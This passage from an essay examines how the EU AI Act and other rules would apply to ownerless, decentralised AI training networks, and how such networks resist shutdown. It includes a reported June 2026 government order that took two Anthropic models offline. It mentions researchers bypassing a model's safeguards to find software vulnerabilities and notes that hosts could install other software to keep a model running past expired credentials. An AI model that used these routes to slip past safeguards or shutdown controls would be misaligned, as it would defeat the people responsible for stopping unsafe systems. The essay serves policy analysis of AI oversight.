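- Providers have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If the code and data are public, any contributor could write these documents.
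- They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The network's designers could filter the text before training began, but it would be hard to deal with complaints that arrived later.
- The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. Providers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In an ownerless network, each host sees only some of the traffic, and nobody has the job of reporting anything.
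- The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An ownerless network has nobody who could carry out the order.

The Act exempts some open-source models from the first of these duties, apart from the data summary, but only if their weights are public. An unextractable model would not qualify, so it would have more paperwork than an open-weight model, although nobody would be clearly responsible for it. Hu and Rong add that even the open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider and don't address pseudonymous developers.

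Regulators could fairly easily find someone to hold responsible for today's networks. Pluralis decided who could join its training run and operated essential parts of the system, and Covenant AI published its model under its own name. Finding someone would be harder with the kind of network Long has in mind, especially if its designers were no longer involved when something went wrong.

### Building the rules into the software

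Hu and Rong distinguish two ways the law can fail. In an accountability gap, the authorities can't identify anyone responsible for a system. In an incapacitation gap, they can identify and punish someone, but the system keeps running.

Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its co-founder Alexey Pertsev received a prison sentence of more than five years in 2024, but the program kept running. However, sanctions sharply reduced its use because intermediaries complied with them.

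A large AI model should be easier to stop than the Ethereum program Tornado Cash, because the model needs expensive GPUs that somebody has to keep paying for. Ethereum's computers run whether or not anyone uses Tornado Cash. Authorities could put pressure on the companies that rent out GPUs, the exchanges where contributors sell their tokens and the businesses that buy access to the model. This pressure would not stop a group determined to run the model at a loss.

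Hu and Rong conclude that governments should focus on the people who design the underlying systems and have them build rules into the software. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the law. They cite two draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum, neither of which is mature or widely used. One requires an agent to register an identity before it can build a reputation or be found by others, and the other withholds payment until an evaluator approves the work.

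Long's credentials already work a bit like this, because the network won't run the model without one. A protocol could go further and make all credentials expire unless independent evaluators renewed them every month. The model would then stop by default if it failed its tests. The hosts could get around this by agreeing to install different software, so the rule would hold only while enough of them accepted it. Hu and Rong recognise a similar risk, that agents will move to blockchains with looser rules.

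Rules built into software give a lot of power to whoever writes them. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions, and protocol learning would struggle with most of them:

- Legitimacy means that the people who write the rules have proper authority to do so. Contributors can authorise rules for themselves, but they have no mandate from everyone else the model might affect.
- Contestability means that people can challenge and change the rules. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures, expiry dates and the option for a group to break away with its own version. In protocol learning, a breakaway group would have to leave the weights behind.
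- Transparency requires a readable explanation of the values and trade-offs in the protocol, as well as public code. A network could provide this if it wanted to.
- Non-domination means that no designer, rich token holder or powerful host can control the system arbitrarily. Pluralis-8B would have failed this test.

Hu and Rong admit that no existing proposal fully meets all four. Their paper is a philosophical argument, and there is little evidence that protocol rules could restrain a large model. But they are right that somebody always controls the design, even when a network is advertised as having no one in charge.

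### The shutdown of June 2026

Central control has its own dangers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter with the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Its older models stayed available.

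The two models had been out for three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports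 that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

Many politicians abroad saw the order as proof that the United States has a "kill switch" for AI that their countries depend on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes calls for European countries to build their own models and pool their computing power. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU discussed access with the White House.

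Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that US officials wanted the models offline for everyone, Americans included, and were not targeting Europe. In his account, they had no clear legal power to recall an AI model at home, so they used export controls, which were the quickest tool available and apply by nationality. He still worries that one government could withdraw a model worldwide after what was reportedly a ninety-minute ultimatum based on undisclosed evidence.

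Supporters of decentralised training immediately used the case to argue for it. crypto.news reports that Brukhman, the founder of CoinFund, an investor in Pluralis, presented decentralised networks as a counterweight to this kind of control and named Pluralis among the companies working on them. The Defiant reports that Bittensor's token rose 11% in the week after the shutdown.

Blockchain Commons, which promotes technology that users control themselves, instead concluded that people should own the model, the hardware and the cryptographic keys, because access that depends on someone else's approval can be withdrawn. This is an argument for open weights. A protocol learning network would be harder for a government to switch off than Anthropic's models, but its users would still need a credential and enough hosts willing to run the model.

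The case is just as useful to people who want powerful models to have an off switch. Officials believed a new model was dangerous, and it was offline the same day, which gave Anthropic time to build a new filter before restoring access. Anthropic considered the order unjustified, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

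Suppose the same order had gone to the 16-stage network described above. If half of its hosts had been American and had all shut down, the model would almost certainly have stayed online. Its users would have avoided a disruption that was probably unnecessary, since Christakis cites reports that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. But the model would have been just as likely to stay online if the danger had been real, and the remaining hosts would have had to agree on who should build a new filter and whether to run it.
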